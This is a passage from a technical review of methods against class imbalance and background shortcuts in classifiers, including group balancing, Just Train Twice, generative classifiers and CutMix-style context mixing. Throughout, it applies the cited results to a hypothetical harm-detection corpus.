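Balancing groups requires someone to know which background matters and to label it in every training example. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured what those labels buy. They compared class and group balancing on Waterbirds and three other datasets:

- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, which the classifier must sort into blond and not blond. The misleading cue is gender, because only 1,387 of the 24,267 blond people are men.
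- CivilComments has 269,038 online comments, of which 30,515 are toxic, a ratio of 7.8 to 1. The cue is a mention of an identity, such as a gender, race or religion.
- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions.

CivilComments is the closest of these to a harm detector. In its training set, 58% of toxic comments and 38% of the others mention an identity, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, compared with 9 for the forum. Balancing the classes still raises the toxic share of comments that mention an identity from 16% to 61%, enough for a classifier to label a comment toxic at the usual threshold based on the mention alone.

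For each method, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The image networks and the language model all started from pretrained weights. Worst-group accuracy on the test data, in per cent, was as follows:

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
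| Ordinary | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| Classes balanced by sampling | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| Classes balanced by removal | 82.4 | 79.9 | 51.2 | 64.9 |
| Groups balanced by sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Groups balanced by removal | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 78.0 |

Group DRO, a method from the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds, continually shifts weight toward whichever group has the highest loss.

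Group balancing did better than class balancing on every dataset, though often by little more than the variation between runs. Class-balanced sampling also raised worst-group accuracy, by about six points on CivilComments, so oversampling does not always reduce accuracy for the group that the shortcut harms. That group often belongs to the rare class, and a classifier that predicts the common class less often will classify more of the group correctly even if it still uses the shortcut.

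Removing an association completely can mean discarding most of the training data. In MultiNLI, only 7% of training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, and balancing all six groups by removal cuts the set from 206,175 pairs to 9,126. Idrissi and colleagues think this discards more data than such a weak cue warrants, and that group DRO did better because it can correct for the cue more gently.

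Sampling the minority more often and removing part of the majority can give the groups the same proportions, but the two methods affect a large network differently. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied networks with far more parameters than they need to fit their training data. As these networks grow, they can become more accurate on average but less accurate on minority groups. Giving the minority more weight didn't prevent this, but discarding part of the majority did.

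They attribute this to training favouring solutions that require the network to memorise fewer examples. On Waterbirds, a classifier that relies on the background has to memorise only the 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water, which make up 5% of the training set. Extra weight makes errors on these images count for more, but the network still has only 240 images to memorise. If every group is cut to 56 images, the background is wrong for half of the remaining 224, so learning to recognise the birds becomes easier than relying on the background and memorising the exceptions.

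For linear classifiers, the difference is mathematical. When logistic regression can separate the training classes perfectly and nothing limits the size of its weights, it converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine its position, so multiplying their importance by nine or by 999 doesn't move it, although removing some of them can.

Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. When they excluded early stopping and strong penalties on large weights, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group-balanced sampling but only 1.5 points for group-balanced removal. They therefore advise practitioners to try removal first if it balances the groups, but advise against removal that balances only the classes.

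Balancing the groups by removing messages is rarely practical for a harm detector. The smallest group in the corpus is the ten harmful messages from elsewhere, so removal would leave ten messages per group, or 40 in all. Balancing by sampling keeps every message but gives each of those ten 2.5% of all training draws, the same share as 8,991 harmless messages from elsewhere combined. A large network would likely memorise the ten messages under these conditions.

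### How long training undoes the balance

LaBonte and colleagues tracked worst-group accuracy over unusually long training runs. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a pretrained image network with 88 million parameters, for 100 passes over Waterbirds and 20 over CelebA. They fine-tuned BERT Base, a pretrained language model from 2018, for 20 passes over CivilComments. They did not stop early, and they trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual, so that the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly.

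On CelebA and CivilComments, oversampling the rare class (also called upsampling) and giving it more weight both raised worst-group accuracy at first. With both methods, worst-group accuracy then collapsed and ended no higher than without balancing.

LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the minority class, which is the blond men in CelebA and the toxic comments that mention no identity in CivilComments. With balanced batches, the network sees each blond person only about 3.4 times per pass and each toxic comment about 4.4 times, or 67 and 88 times over the whole run. In the corpus, a single pass would show each harmful message 500 times. The minority groups were also much larger than ten, with 1,387 photographs and 12,731 comments.

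Overfitting is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The collapse occurred on the two datasets with larger class imbalances, 5.7 to 1 and 7.8 to 1, but not on Waterbirds, where the imbalance was 3.3 to 1. These three datasets differ in many other ways, so the results can't establish a threshold for imbalance. LaBonte and colleagues repeated the image experiments with two other families of networks, and the collapse on CelebA appeared in both, so it isn't specific to one architecture.

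Removing common-class examples, which they call subsetting, avoided the collapse and gave the best result on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. On Waterbirds it was harmful. The reason lies in which class contains the small group:

| Group | Training examples | After balancing classes by removal |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 184 | about 56 |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 |
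| CelebA: men who are not blond | 66,874 | about 11,700 |
| CelebA: blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 |

In CelebA, the common class is split almost evenly between men and women, so many of both remain after removal. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water were already scarce, and removal discards more than two thirds of them. The corpus resembles Waterbirds because few of its harmless messages come from the forum. Cutting the harmless class to 100 messages would leave about ten from the forum, and the detector would have only those ten examples from which to learn that forum messages can be harmless.

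The results seem to conflict with Idrissi and colleagues' advice against removing data by class, but the two teams trained their classifiers differently. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training, which helps oversampling perform at its best. Without such tuning, removing data may be safer than oversampling when the common class has no small group to lose.

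LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise called mixture balancing, which first removes common-class examples at random until the imbalance reaches a milder ratio, then balances the batches by oversampling the rare class. For the corpus, keeping 10,000 harmless messages would give a ratio of 100 to 1. Each harmful message would then appear about 50 times per pass over the reduced data, instead of 500 times per pass over the full corpus, and about 1,000 harmless forum messages would remain.

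The method beat the alternatives on two of the three datasets. With a starting ratio of 2 to 1, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 79.9% for plain oversampling. On CivilComments, it reached 77.6% with a starting ratio of 3 to 1. On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not match removal. Removing the data matters, because using all the examples and only making the batches less balanced worked less well.

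Early stopping also seems to prevent most of the collapse, but it is hard to know when to stop without group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 13 points on average for class-balanced sampling and 17 for group-balanced sampling. LaBonte and colleagues got better results with worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever class does worse. Selecting by this measure led to the same balancing method as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

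For the corpus, worst-class accuracy would offer less protection against the shortcut. A detector that catches every harmful forum message, misses the ten from elsewhere and makes no other mistakes would score 90%. It would therefore beat a detector that catches 85% of harmful messages from each source and scores 85%, even though the first detector relies on the shortcut.

### Remedies that need few group labels

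Several methods try to correct for unlabelled backgrounds. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier's own mistakes to find likely exceptions. It first trains an ordinary classifier for a limited number of passes, long enough to learn the easy cues but too short to memorise the exceptions. It then trains a second classifier on data in which the training examples that the first one got wrong appear several times.

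On Waterbirds, the first classifier misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of its mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments, close to the 69.9% that group DRO achieved there with full group labels. Average accuracy dropped by about four points across four datasets.

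The method trains without group labels but still uses them to choose its settings, such as when to stop training the first classifier. When the settings were chosen for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. About 120 validation images with group labels were enough on Waterbirds, and about 13 of those would be waterbirds on land. But finding 13 harmful messages from outside the forum would mean searching about 130,000 new messages like those in the corpus.

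Much of the apparent gain may also come from comparison with a weak baseline. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary training just as thoroughly, *Just Train Twice* averaged 74.1% over the four datasets, ordinary training averaged 73.5%, and simply balancing the classes by sampling averaged 76.2%.

The first stage also has a problem when harm is rare, because an ordinary classifier trained on the corpus would flag almost nothing. Its mistakes would be the 100 harmful messages from both sources, and repeating those is plain oversampling. A mild version of this problem appeared on the Waterbirds dataset, where waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common among the mistakes as in the training set. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because waterbirds are the rarer class.

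Balancing the classes in the first stage should help. If that classifier then followed the forum rule, its mistakes would be the ten harmful messages from elsewhere and the 9,990 harmless ones from the forum. Giving these nine times their class-balanced weight would balance all four groups without using group labels. In practice, the mistakes would also include mislabelled messages, which would get nine times the weight too.

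Last-layer retraining is based on the more optimistic assumption that a network learns features of both the content and the background, but gives too much weight to the background in its last layer. If this holds, retraining that layer is enough. The retraining is done as in cRT, but on a small set with balanced groups, so that the background no longer predicts the label.

The method needs group labels for that small set and is much less useful without them. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested a version that balances only the classes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 50.5% to 68.9% on CelebA and from 53.3% to 58.1% on CivilComments, but fell from 32.2% to 31.6% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds figures are low because these networks were not pretrained, so they may never have learned good bird features for a new last layer to use.

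The shortage of examples also limits the version with group labels. A group-balanced set from the corpus has at most 40 messages, while BERT Base represents each text as 768 numbers. A last layer with 768 inputs can usually fit 40 messages perfectly in many different ways, most of which have little to do with harm. According to LaBonte and colleagues, the original method averages the last layers trained on ten balanced subsets. This brings in more of the common examples, but the same ten harmful messages from elsewhere would appear in every subset.

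A generative classifier learns the probability of an input given each label, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each label given the input, which an ordinary classifier learns directly. Li and colleagues put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker at the start of each training comment and trained a small language model to predict the comment word by word. To classify a new comment, they computed its probability with each marker and chose the marker that made the comment more probable. They did the equivalent for images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures.

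A generative classifier is meant to keep learning after it has found a shortcut. Once an ordinary classifier can confidently label most examples from their background, its loss on them is close to zero and it learns little more from them. A generative classifier still has to predict the rest of each input. Measurements on CivilComments support this explanation. The training signal from majority-group comments soon faded in the ordinary classifier but grew slightly in the generative one.

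Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and chose settings without group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 32.2% with ordinary training to 79.4% on Waterbirds, and from 53.3% to 61.4% on CivilComments. They also tested tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, which is much like testing a detector on harmful messages from a new forum. Accuracy there rose from 78.3% to 90.8%.

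The result for text is the weakest of these. Ordinary accuracy on CivilComments fell from 90.6% to 79.8%, which would mean many more false alarms on a platform where most comments are harmless. Part of the gain in the worst group may also come from a different decision threshold. The generative classifier chooses the marker that makes the comment more probable, which treats both classes as equally common, whereas the ordinary classifier learned that only 11% of comments are toxic. The generative classifier beat the class-balanced last layer, which makes a similar correction, by only 3.3 points. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, pretrained BERT with class-balanced sampling reached 67.5%, though with settings chosen using group labels.

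Li and colleagues say that generative classifiers currently take too much computation to be practical, especially for images. A two-class text detector needs only two passes per message, so computation matters less than the kind of evidence available. In a simplified mathematical model, the generative method ignored the shortcut when the true cue was highly consistent, but did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data when that cue was noisy. Harmful intent is seldom as consistent in wording as a duck's bill is in photographs. In the corpus, a generative classifier would have to learn how people write harmful messages from 100 examples, 90 of them in the forum's slang.

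## How does pasting rare examples into common contexts work?

Context mixing makes new training examples by placing content from one example in the context of another. Suppose we could move each harmful message in the corpus into the context of a randomly chosen harmless message. About 10% of the new harmful examples would then be set in the gaming forum, the same share as among harmless messages, so the forum would no longer be evidence of harm. Repeating the original messages, by contrast, leaves the forum's likelihood ratio at 9. Real methods separate content from context less cleanly, and researchers have developed them mostly on images.

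### Blending two images

Mixup makes no attempt to separate content from context. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond*, date it to 2018. It averages two images pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion:

x_new = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

y_new = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and a label y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. With λ = 0.7, mixing a photograph of a dog with one of a cat gives an image in which every pixel is 70% dog photograph and 30% cat photograph, and the label is 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. SMOTE also interpolates between two examples, but it takes both from the same rare class, so the label stays the same.

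Mixup samples both images at their natural frequencies, so it does little to correct class imbalance. In the corpus, only 0.2% of random pairs would include a harmful message.

*Remix* (2020) keeps Mixup's images but tilts the labels toward the rare class. *From SMOTE to Mixup for Deep Imbalanced Classification* (2023) describes the two conditions for doing so: one class must be sufficiently more common than the other, and the blend must meet a second threshold. Let λ be the common image's share of the blend, and let n_c and n_r be the numbers of training examples in the common and the rare class. The common class's share of the label is then

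λ_y = 0 if n_c/n_r ≥ κ and λ < τ

λ_y = λ otherwise,

where κ and τ are constants. With κ = 3 and τ = 0.5, a blend that is 40% common image and 60% rare image gets an entirely rare label. A blend that is 75% common image keeps the label 0.75 common and 0.25 rare. The purpose is to move the decision boundary toward the common class.

Remix improved some methods and hurt others when Park and colleagues tested it. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, it raised accuracy from 38.6% to 40.0% for cross-entropy and from 41.1% to 45.8% for cross-entropy with deferred reweighting. It lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 44.0% for RIDE. On ImageNet-LT, it left cross-entropy almost unchanged and lowered balanced softmax from 51.0% to 49.2%. Park and colleagues think that relabelling cannot make up for drawing so few rare images. Balanced softmax may also have lost accuracy because it already corrects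 for class frequency, and relabelling corrects for it again.

### Pasting a rectangle

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, replaced a rectangle in one image with the same rectangle from another:

x_new = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

y_new = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B

The mask M is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For an image of width W and height H, the rectangle measures W√(1 − λ) by H√(1 − λ), so it covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image. Its position is random.

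For example, a patch from an image of a rare otter might be pasted into an image of a common dog, with both images 32 by 32 pixels and λ = 0.75. The patch is 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 of the image's 1,024 pixels, so the new image is labelled 0.75 dog and 0.25 otter. If the patch's centre is only four pixels from the left edge, four of its columns fall outside the image. The patch then covers 192 pixels, and the label becomes 0.8125 dog and 0.1875 otter. Because some patches are cut off at the edges this way, the patch covers about 32% of the image on average when λ is uniform between 0 and 1.

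The loss for a mixed label is the weighted sum of the losses for its two classes. If the network gives the 16-by-16 example a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.2 for otter, the loss is −0.75 ln 0.6 − 0.25 ln 0.2 = 0.79. The otter contributes slightly more than half of that because the network gave it such a low probability.

On the full, balanced ImageNet, Yun and colleagues raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.3% to 77.4% with Mixup and to 78.6% with CutMix. CutMix also improved the network's accuracy at locating objects by one point, whereas Mixup reduced it by half a point. Yun and colleagues suggest that Mixup's blended images look unnatural at every point and make it unclear which cues the network should use, while a patch pasted by CutMix still looks like part of a photograph.

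CutMix weights the label of a pasted patch by the patch's area, regardless of what the patch shows. If a rectangle cut from a snow goose photograph contains only grass, the combined image will still be labeled partly "snow goose".

### Context-rich minority oversampling

Park and colleagues adapted CutMix to long-tailed data by drawing its two images from different distributions. They call the method context-rich minority oversampling (CMO). Each training step goes as follows:

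1. Draw a batch of background images at the natural class frequencies, so that most come from common classes.
2. Draw an equally large batch of foreground images, with weights that favour rare classes.
3. Choose a rectangle at random and copy it from each foreground image to the same place in a background image.
4. Mix the two labels by area and train on the result, using any loss function.

Training on CIFAR-100-LT ended with three passes without CMO, so that the model finished on unaltered images. On ImageNet-LT, CMO added only about 4% to the time per batch.

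Park and colleagues made the foreground weights proportional to 1/n_k^r and chose r = 1. Their formula defines these weights as class probabilities, which would make the rarest class of CIFAR-100-LT appear 100 times as often among the patches as the most common class. But they also describe the choice as the common practice for balancing a dataset, which fits if each weight applies to an image rather than a class. Every class would then supply 1% of the patches.

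On that second reading, CMO repeats rare images as often as class-balanced sampling does, but pastes them into different backgrounds. It also partly rebalances how much each class counts in the loss. Since patches cover 32% of an image on average, the smallest class's share of all label weight rises from 0.05% to 0.35%, while the largest class's share falls from 4.6% to 3.5%. The imbalance ratio, measured by label weight, drops from 100 to about 10.

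Park and colleagues compared several versions on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100. They used ResNet-32 and ordinary cross-entropy throughout, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Training method | All | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 38.6 | 65.3 | 37.6 | 8.7 |
| CMO | 43.9 | 70.4 | 42.5 | 14.4 |
| Plain CutMix, both images at natural frequencies | 39.6 (printed as 35.6) | 71.0 | 37.9 | 4.9 |
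| CMO with the roles reversed | 40.1 | 64.7 | 40.2 | 11.3 |
| CMO with both images from the rare-weighted distribution | 37.9 | 58.3 | 40.4 | 11.2 |
| CMO with Mixup instead of CutMix | 38.0 | 54.8 | 40.2 | 15.9 |
| Oversampling with colour changes | 34.7 | 58.9 | 34.4 | 6.8 |
| Oversampling with blurring | 31.1 | 54.7 | 28.8 | 6.2 |

The overall accuracy reported for plain CutMix is almost certainly a misprint. The benchmark has 35 many-shot, 35 medium-shot and 30 few-shot classes, so the accuracies in the other three columns imply an overall figure of 39.6%. The same calculation matches the reported figure in every other row. Plain CutMix therefore seems to have raised overall accuracy slightly, although it nearly halved few-shot accuracy.

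The results also depended on the weights. Milder weights (r = 0.5) gave 42.6% overall and 9.5% on few-shot classes, while stronger weights (r = 2) gave 40.1% and 12.3%. Park and colleagues suggest that very strong weights leave too little variety among the patches.

The result for effective-number weights, 39.5% overall and only 4.7% on few-shot classes, is hard to believe. With the constant that Park and colleagues specify, the largest and smallest classes' weights differ by a factor of 98, compared with 100 for r = 1, so the two runs should have been nearly identical. Instead, the accuracies almost exactly match those of plain CutMix, which suggests that this run drew its patches at close to natural frequencies, perhaps because of a different constant or a programming error.

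### Results on larger datasets

On ImageNet-LT, Park and colleagues added CMO to five training methods. Each cell gives accuracy without and then with CMO, in per cent:

| Training method | All | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 41.6 → 49.1 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 33.8 → 42.3 | 5.8 → 20.5 |
| Cross-entropy with deferred reweighting | 50.1 → 51.4 | 61.7 → 60.8 | 47.3 → 48.6 | 28.8 → 35.5 |
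| LDAM with deferred reweighting | 49.8 → 51.1 | 60.4 → 62.0 | 46.9 → 47.4 | 30.7 → 30.8 |
| Balanced softmax | 51.0 → 52.3 | 60.9 → 62.0 | 48.8 → 49.1 | 32.1 → 36.7 |
| RIDE, three branches | 54.9 → 56.2 | 66.2 → 66.4 | 51.7 → 53.9 | 34.9 → 35.6 |

CMO added 7.5 points to plain cross-entropy but only 1.3 points to each of the methods that already address imbalance, as expected if CMO works partly by rebalancing. Plain CutMix reached 45.5%, so about half of the gain over cross-entropy came simply from mixing images. However, the cross-entropy baseline comes from another paper, so differences in training may account for some of that half.

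Accuracy on rare classes sometimes rose while accuracy on common ones fell, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. On ImageNet-LT, combining CMO with cross-entropy and deferred reweighting lowered many-shot accuracy by 0.9 points and raised few-shot accuracy by 6.7 points. On iNaturalist 2018, adding CMO to balanced softmax lowered many-shot accuracy from 70.0% to 68.8% and raised few-shot accuracy from 69.9% to 72.3%. Adding it to RIDE lowered many-shot accuracy from 70.2% to 68.7% and raised few-shot accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1%. With plain cross-entropy, CMO improved accuracy on both common and rare classes in both datasets.

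CMO did better with longer training. After 400 passes over ImageNet-LT with stronger random image changes, balanced softmax with CMO reached 58.0% overall and 44.2% on few-shot classes, compared with 55.0% and 33.0% for a published run without CMO. That is still a good result for a ResNet-50. In a 2026 comparison by Wan and colleagues, methods without pretraining scored between 54.3% and 57.0%, though under a different training schedule.

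Fine-tuned versions of CLIP scored between 73.2% and 78.8% in the same comparison. Park and colleagues trained their networks from random weights, so it is unclear whether CMO would improve a model already pretrained on images of many objects in many settings.

### Blending in backgrounds without changing the label

Context-shift augmentation, from the resampling study by Shi and colleagues, tries to transfer only the background of a common image. It trains two classifiers at once that share features but have separate last layers. One trains on images at their natural frequencies, while the other trains on class-balanced samples and is the only one used for predictions after training.

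The method takes backgrounds from images for which the naturally sampled classifier gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.8. For each image, it computes an activation map and inverts it into a mask, where regions with little influence on the prediction have values near 1. It stores the image and mask in a small memory bank, where new entries replace the oldest. Most stored images come from common classes because natural sampling keeps the dataset's class imbalance.

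Each class-balanced image x_r is then blended with a stored image x_c and its mask M:

x_new = λM ⊙ x_c + (1 − λM) ⊙ x_r,

where λ is again random between 0 and 1. Take λ = 0.5. Where the mask is 0.9, probably background in the stored image, the new pixel is 45% stored image and 55% rare image. Where the mask is 0.1, probably part of the stored object, the stored image contributes only 5%.

The combined example keeps the label of x_r, because the added background is supposed to contain nothing relevant to any class. This rule suits harm detection better than mixing labels by area, because a threat in a long, friendly thread is still a threat even if it makes up only 2% of the words.

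The method only partly separates rare objects from their backgrounds. The mask marks the object in the common image, not the one in the rare image, so the added background can cover the rare object. Accuracy was lower when λ was always 1, and Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to covered objects. Much of the rare image's own background also remains, so the method only weakens a misleading cue.

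The maps may be wrong, particularly for rare classes, where Wan and colleagues found that they drift away from the object. Taking maps mainly from well-learned common images should limit this. But adding a threshold for "well-learned" raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT only from 45.5% with no threshold to 45.8% with a threshold of 0.8. Natural sampling may already select enough good images, or the method may not need accurate maps. Blending in whole images, with the labels still unchanged, would help distinguish between these explanations.

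After 100 passes over the ImageNet-LT training data, context-shift augmentation reached 23.8% accuracy on few-shot classes, compared with 20.5% for CMO with cross-entropy. CMO was more accurate on many-shot classes, at 67.0% compared with 63.6%. Overall accuracy was similar, at 49.7% for context-shift augmentation and 49.1% for CMO.

The few-shot advantage probably doesn't come from better backgrounds, because context-shift augmentation includes a class-balanced last layer, while this version of CMO has no separate correction for class frequency. Retraining the last layer (cRT) reached 26.1% on few-shot classes without context mixing, and CMO with deferred reweighting reached 35.5%. Context-shift augmentation did better than cRT on many-shot classes (63.6% against 58.8%) and medium-shot classes (47.0% against 44.0%).

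It also added little to a stronger method. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, it raised balanced contrastive learning from 51.9% to 52.6%.

### Contexts from pretrained models

Newer tools can cut out objects much more precisely than a random rectangle or an activation map. *Long-tail learning with context-aware re-sampling* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2027) proposes two versions of a method called CARE. One uses the pretrained models DINO and SAM to find an object, trace its outline and paste it into another image. The other uses a diffusion model to generate new images from an original and a text prompt, so that the surroundings vary. The paper reports that CARE limits the loss of accuracy on both common and rare classes and generalises considerably better than conventional resampling.

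Conventional resampling is a weak baseline for photographs because it often does worse than no resampling. CARE also brings in knowledge from outside the training set. A diffusion model trained on thousands of pictures of snow geese can generate one from an angle that no image in the classifier's training set shows, so an improvement may not come from the new surroundings. A fairer baseline would be a classifier that starts from a comparable pretrained model and uses no context mixing.

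Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Decision Boundary-aware Generation for Long-tailed Learning* that transferring information from common to rare classes when generating images helps balance the classifier, but also mixes features of different classes and makes their decision boundaries overlap. For a harm detector, the equivalent mistake would be a generated "harmful" message that picked up harmless content along with its new context.

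### Contexts, labels or more rare examples?

CMO could help rare classes by showing them in more varied contexts, by softening labels, or by giving rare classes more weight in training. If the benefit came entirely from the extra weight, a detector's operator could often use a simpler rebalancing method instead of constructing new contexts.

Softer labels are the easiest explanation to rule out as the main one. Park and colleagues argue that mixed labels make the network less overconfident. That may be true, but plain CutMix also mixes labels, and it lowered few-shot accuracy. On balanced CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues tried label smoothing, which softens labels without changing the images. Its error rate was 16.7%, slightly worse than the 16.5% of ordinary training, while CutMix reduced the error to 14.5%. Context-shift augmentation also improves accuracy on rare classes without mixing labels.

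The effect of giving rare classes extra weight is harder to separate from the effect of pasting them into common contexts. CMO differs from plain CutMix only in how it samples patches, and this change raised few-shot accuracy from 4.9% to 14.4%. But the change increased both the number of rare patches and the number of common backgrounds they appeared in, so either could have contributed to the gain.

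The other versions of CMO provide some evidence that more label weight alone is not enough to improve few-shot accuracy. If the sampling weights apply to individual images, drawing both images from the rare-weighted distribution gives the smallest class 1% of the label weight, almost three times its share under CMO, but few-shot accuracy was lower, at 11.2%. Reversing the two images' roles gives that class about 0.7%, twice its share under CMO, and few-shot accuracy was 11.3%.

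Park and colleagues suggest that the result for reversed roles occurs because the pasted patch often hides the rare object. This seems doubtful, because the reversed version keeps about 68% of the rare image on average, while CMO keeps 32%. A simpler explanation is that the reversed version also keeps most of the rare image's original background, so the network sees that background repeatedly.

Pasting a sharp rectangle doesn't seem necessary for rare classes. With the same sampling, Mixup scored 15.9% on few-shot classes, slightly above the 14.4% for CMO, which uses CutMix. CutMix did better on common classes, with 70.4% against Mixup's 54.8%. Mixup overlays an entire common image on the rare one, so it also varies the context, although it obscures the object.

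The best evidence for context comes from an experiment in which Shi and colleagues removed the memory bank of backgrounds but kept the two classifiers, the class-balanced sampling and the unmixed labels. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Training method | All | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced sampling, one classifier | 34.1 | 59.5 | 31.1 | 6.2 |
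| Two classifiers, no added backgrounds | 41.2 | 65.1 | 41.9 | 10.7 |
| Two classifiers, added backgrounds | 45.8 | 64.3 | 49.7 | 18.2 |

Adding backgrounds raised few-shot accuracy by 7.5 points and overall accuracy by 4.6 points. Softer labels and more rare examples can't explain this, because neither changed when the backgrounds were added. However, moving from one classifier to two had already raised overall accuracy by 7.1 points. More than half of the method's advantage over class-balanced sampling therefore came from learning shared features partly on naturally sampled images.

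Repeating rare images may not be necessary. When Shi and colleagues kept the added backgrounds but replaced class-balanced sampling with natural sampling and logit adjustment, overall accuracy rose to 47.2% and few-shot accuracy to 26.1%. Combining class-balanced sampling with logit adjustment raised few-shot accuracy further, to 31.4%, but lowered many-shot accuracy to 48.7% and overall accuracy to 45.0%. They did not report results for natural sampling and logit adjustment without the backgrounds, so these runs don't show how much the backgrounds contributed.

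New backgrounds may help only by making the repeated images harder to memorise, and even the experiment with the memory bank doesn't rule this out. Park and colleagues' runs with colour changes and blurring suggest that arbitrary changes don't have the same benefit. But these runs are weak controls, because blurring a 32 by 32 pixel image also destroys much of the object.

A more direct test would blend each rare image with backgrounds from other images of its own class, keeping the label, number of repeats and blend strength the same. This would change the pixels without adding new kinds of scenery. If it helped as much as blending with backgrounds from common classes, the benefit would come from varying the repeats, not from breaking the link between a rare class and its usual surroundings.

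## Does context mixing remove background shortcuts or create new ones?

Context mixing can do both. In the image experiments below, networks trained on images in which only the backgrounds were mixed relied less on backgrounds, while those trained on images with random rectangles pasted in relied on them slightly more. Both kinds of mixing can also leave traces that a classifier learns to use as new cues.

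The accuracy gains from context mixing don't show whether it removes background shortcuts or creates new ones. Test images in CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT have the usual surroundings for their class, so a network can score higher on snow geese by getting better at recognising the places where people photograph them. To find out whether the network ignores the background, researchers have to change the background while keeping the object, or remove the object.

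### Tests that separate objects from backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built such tests from ImageNet-9, a balanced set of photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. The tests are also known as the Background Challenge. The main versions are:

| Test | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | Kept | Black |
| Background only | Covered with a repeated strip of the surroundings | Kept |
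| Same-class background | Kept | From another image of the same class |
| Random background | Kept | From an image of a random class |

The background gap is the accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy with random ones. Both tests use pasted objects, which can have rough edges and traces of their old surroundings. The subtraction cancels most of the effect of pasting and leaves the effect of the background's class.

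A ResNet-50 trained on a larger version of ImageNet-9 scored 96.3% on unaltered images, 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. The background gap is the difference between the last two scores, 14.3 points. Comparing random backgrounds with unaltered images would have overstated the gap at 20.7 points, because 6.4 of those points were lost even when the new background came from the right class. The same network scored 43.6% on backgrounds alone, where guessing would give 11%.

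A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0 points and scored 17.8% on backgrounds alone. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training images explained the difference, but each had only a small effect. Broad pretraining may therefore reduce reliance on backgrounds, but the reason is still unclear.

Averages also don't show the worst cases. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a standard network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This matters if people can choose the context in which a classifier receives their content.

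In the object-only test, the black background may itself affect the prediction because it is unusual. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds. If accuracy differs much among the three, the blank background is not neutral.

### Rectangles compared with backgrounds

Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, used these tests to compare Mixup, CutMix and a method that mixes only backgrounds. They used self-supervised training on ImageNet-9, in which a network learns, without class labels, to give similar features to differently altered versions of the same image. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the classes from those features. The classes were balanced, so class imbalance cannot explain the results.

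Their method, background mixup, computes a map A of where the object is in image x_1. It then takes a patch of background from a second image and repeats it to fill a whole picture b_2. The new image is

x_new = A ⊙ x_1 + (1 − A) ⊙ b_2.

The map A sets the original image's share of each new pixel, so a pixel where A is 0.9 is 90% original image and 10% new background. This protects the object that the network is supposed to recognise, which context-shift augmentation does not do.

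Mo and colleagues tested two self-supervised methods, MoCo v2 and BYOL, with these results in per cent (the gap is in percentage points):

| Training | Unaltered images | Background only | Same-class background | Random background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 89.17 | 44.91 | 80.98 | 60.34 | 20.64 |
| with Mixup | 88.51 | 44.41 | 80.85 | 60.68 | 20.17 |
| with CutMix | 88.72 | 47.99 | 81.48 | 59.05 | 22.43 |
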